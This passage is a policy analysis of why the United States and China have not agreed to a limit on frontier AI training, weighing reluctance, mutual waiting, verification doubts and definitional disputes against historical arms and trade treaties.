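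At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, rejected the American calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao does not speak for the government, but his answer was much clearer than the foreign ministry's.

### Do the governments want a limit?

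Perhaps there is no limit because neither the United States nor China wants one. Trump's statements support this for the United States, and Gao's suggest something similar about China. Mint reports that Chinese AI executives, unlike some of their American counterparts, have generally not asked for a slowdown, and that their government treats AI as a source of economic growth and global power.

The US government was willing to hold back American models it considered dangerous, although it did not stop the companies from training more. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

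Washington also tries to restrict training in China, so it seems to want a limit on frontier training as long as the limit applies mainly to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

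China might have its own reasons to want an international limit on frontier AI training. The Center for American Progress suggests that a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably sees a rushed American model as the greatest danger. This is plausible, but it is an American think tank's inference, and Beijing has not stated it as policy.

A proposal from either government to cap its own training, or a domestic law that did so, would be strong evidence against this explanation. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her appeal is far from a law. Before the September summit, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, left the question open. Its headline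 continues with "Don't count them out either", and according to its summary, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

### Waiting for the other side

Bessent's reason for not pausing was that China would not pause. Taken literally, this means the United States might pause if China did. China has also set a condition. In a late August post that many observers read as a signal before the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that any rules were equally effective against its own companies. CCTV named Anthropic and asked for third-party audits.

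The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets much of this demand. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. I expect Beijing to find this less convincing, because a single state's law does little to guarantee what the federal government will do.

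A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a government is really waiting for its rival. Suppose that it values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival stops | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 4 | 0 |
| It keeps racing | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival really stops, stopping is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above two thirds. This government would sign if inspectors could make it more than two-thirds confident that the rival would stop.

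If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects a lasting advantage, then racing is better whatever the rival does. Inspection would help only if the rival could detect cheating and resume training before the cheater had gained much.

Bessent's remark fits the first government, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen fit the second. The Center for American Progress is also unsure whether Chinese cooperation would change American policy. Either government could settle the question by publicly offering to stop at a stated ceiling if the other stopped too and admitted inspectors. If the other accepted, the main obstacle would have been that each was waiting for the other to move, but if it refused even with good inspection, it probably preferred to race.

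Muhammad Amir, who wrote the Australian Institute's article, thinks such an offer is now politically out of reach. He concedes that serious proposals are for a conditional slowdown among the few developers at the frontier. But states link AI to survival and military advantage, and each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had. He therefore recommends measures he thinks benefit a country whatever others do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis communication. The results of the September and November summits look a lot like what he recommends.

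His argument is weaker on whether those measures are self-enforcing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. An army that waits for a human to approve each strike loses some of that speed, so it too has a reason to care what its rival does.

### Doubts about checking

In *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk but sign nothing. It notes that Japan left the Washington naval treaty and built without limits after its rivals had planned their fleets around the treaty, and that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that a signed limit on AI would restrain only the party that complied, because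 AI has nothing to measure like a warship's tonnage and inspectors could not tell a compliant research programme from a forbidden one.

R Street's argument is a good one against a treaty without inspections, but the historical cases don't support much more than that. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty, and the limits stayed in force during that time, so the other parties knew it was leaving. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, three years before signing. Training computation is also a rough equivalent of tonnage, although better algorithms make it a worse measure every year. R Street's argument is stronger when applied to restrictions on research, because a small team may produce very little that inspectors could measure.

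Choussat and Khoja argue, by contrast, that inspectors inside the laboratories could verify a slowdown with existing methods, so only political will is missing. They think it could emerge quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or helped terrorists, because such harms would reach both countries wherever the model came from.

Their conclusion separates the political obstacle from the technical one, but governments will consider the two together. A government may be unwilling to sign because this kind of inspection would let its rival read its companies' code. Technology that revealed less could make that government more willing, so technical work on verification is still necessary even if the obstacle is political.

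Verification was the obstacle in the nuclear test-ban talks. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and in August they signed a ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. There has been no comparable public dispute in the AI talks over the number of inspectors or their access. The United States and China have not even agreed to announce large training runs, a step that would require little inspection. Doubts about verification may well sink a future negotiation over a limit, but they do little to explain why one has not begun. This explanation would be much more convincing if a serious offer of a ceiling had failed over inspection terms.

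### What counts as dangerous

Even governments that want a limit and trust the inspectors could disagree about what to limit. The CCTV post reasonably called for a distinction between a genuine security threat and "merely technological competition". The two governments would probably draw that line in different places, because each can describe its own complaint as a security matter and the other's as a commercial one. Washington complains that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones and that attackers use Chinese models, while Beijing complains about chip controls.

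Even shared terms cause trouble. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, notes that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many different ways. Western experts disagree too. The Fudan analysis cites Gary Marcus, who thinks Anthropic presented faster programming under human supervision as AI improving itself, and Yann LeCun, who thinks current language models lack the physical understanding needed for human-level intelligence. This disagreement makes it easy for a government that doesn't want a limit to find an expert who sees no urgency.

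Both governments worry about terrorists and criminals using AI, and both say humans should stay in control of it. According to Mint, China's updated safety framework, published on 14 September, warns that AI could make large-scale cyberattacks easier and that progress might exceed people's ability to control it. The Chinese side has also suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm.

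A compute ceiling would avoid part of the dispute over which capabilities are dangerous, since two governments can agree on 10²⁶ FLOP for different reasons. The lack of a shared definition would prove to be a minor obstacle if governments agreed on a list of dangerous capabilities and still refused any limit, but it would look much more serious if they began negotiating a ceiling and stopped because they could not agree on its purpose.

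On the record so far, the two governments' reluctance and each one's waiting for the other explain the absence of a limit better than the other two explanations do. Both have publicly rejected or avoided the idea, and neither has allowed a test of whether the other would accept a limit. But private talks may have gone further than public statements, and a serious incident could change either government's position within weeks.

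### Where trade and arms agreements mislead

Earlier agreements help show how clauses work, but they are less reliable for predicting whether governments will accept those clauses. AI training differs in several ways from the activities those agreements regulated.

| Activity | Who carried it out | How quickly it changed | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising tariffs | Many governments | Duties could change within days | Sales, until others retaliated |
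| Building battleships | Five navies in the 1922 treaty | About four years for one ship | A few extra ships, hard to hide |
| Testing nuclear weapons | Three governments in 1958 | Years between major designs | Better weapons, on top of an existing arsenal |
| Frontier AI training | A few companies, mostly in two countries | New models every few months | Possibly a lead that grows by itself |

An AI limit might be easier to start than the convention on import bans, which needed 18 ratifications and failed when Poland refused, because it could begin with two countries. Fudan University objects that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups also develop AI. Very few of them can afford a frontier run today, but that could change. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 90-day run that now takes 40,000 H100s would take only about 1,500 in three years.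 The naval treaties are therefore a closer comparison for a short agreement among a few parties than for a long one.

Private ownership also changes the negotiation. Governments owned the battleships and the bombs, so they could stop by giving an order. To stop AI training, they need laws that bind companies with investors, customers and chip contracts. Companies can help. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, supported international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, and could later sell substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed coordinated pacing, but a developer that stopped training would have only its existing models to sell. Rival companies that agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law, which may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism as well as a verifiable one.

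Anthropic's report cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a reason to think that verification is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, six years after formal talks began, and agreed to destroy whole classes of missiles. The Fudan analysis replies that arms control usually deals with stable technologies. A missile of a given range was the same weapon when the talks ended as when they began. If negotiators took six years to agree on a fixed compute ceiling for AI training while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training a model at that ceiling would be equivalent to using 729 times as much compute at the start of the talks.

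The value of being first may be the most important difference, and it is also the least certain. A country that broke a tariff agreement gained some sales, and its partners could respond with duties of their own. If a leading AI model can do much of the work of building the next one, a few months of cheating might produce a lead that no later response could remove. Governments would then be in the position of the second government in the calculation above, which races whatever its rival does. If rivals can instead copy new methods within months, as they often have so far, being first is worth much less and the old agreements are a better guide. Governments have to decide before they know which is true, and a government that believes it is ahead has the most to lose by assuming that the lead doesn't matter.
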